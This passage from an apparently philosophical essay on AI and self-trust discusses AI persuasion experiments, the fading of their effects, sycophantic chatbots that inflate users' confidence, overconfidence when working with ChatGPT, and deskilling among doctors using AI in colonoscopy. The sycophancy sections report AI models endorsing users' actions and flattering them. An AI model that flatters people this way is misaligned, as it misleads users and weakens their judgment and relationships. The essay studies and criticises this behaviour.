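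Part of the remedy comes from Briggs's repair of the Reflection principle. The researchers in the experiment chose which side the AI would argue, so its persuasiveness was no evidence that its side was right. The woman is like someone who knows that Persi the magician will persuade her of whatever he says. She should discount in advance the change of opinion she expects, except for the part that comes from learning true things she didn't know. That part may be large, since some of the models in the study were more accurate than the human persuaders. To find out how large, she can wait a few days, look up the claims that moved her most, and ask a system to argue the opposite side.

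In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of them had taken part. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. Zagzebski might say that most of the new opinions didn't survive. But the fading doesn't show that anyone reconsidered and rejected what the AI told them, because people also forget good reasons, as Sally forgot where she had read about broccoli. The participants were online-study volunteers talking to strangers, and repeated conversations with a familiar chatbot might have more lasting effects.

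### How AI changes people's trust in themselves

A flattering AI system makes people surer of the opinions they already have, instead of persuading them of different ones. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* uses the term "artificial confidence" for certainty that comes from the way a conversation goes rather than from the evidence. People ask leading questions, get agreeable answers and take them for independent support. The review cites mathematical models in which even an ideal reasoner becomes falsely confident after talking to a mildly sycophantic chatbot, and knowing about the sycophancy doesn't fully protect her.

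In October 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated these answers as better and trusted the system more, although the flattery gave them more reason to doubt it.

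People also misjudge how well they do with an AI system's help. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logical reasoning problems with ChatGPT. The participants scored about 3 points higher than people normally do without it, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI judged their own scores less accurately. The participants were right to be more confident than they would have been alone, but they were too confident.

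By Jones's standard, self-trust should roughly match competence, but someone who works with AI can become less competent without it and not notice. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain some of the drop. Lange hopes that doctors who keep looking for reasons to overrule a system will keep their skills. But a doctor who relies on her old record to decide when to overrule it may be trusting an ability she has partly lost, and she can find out only by sometimes working without the system and checking the results.
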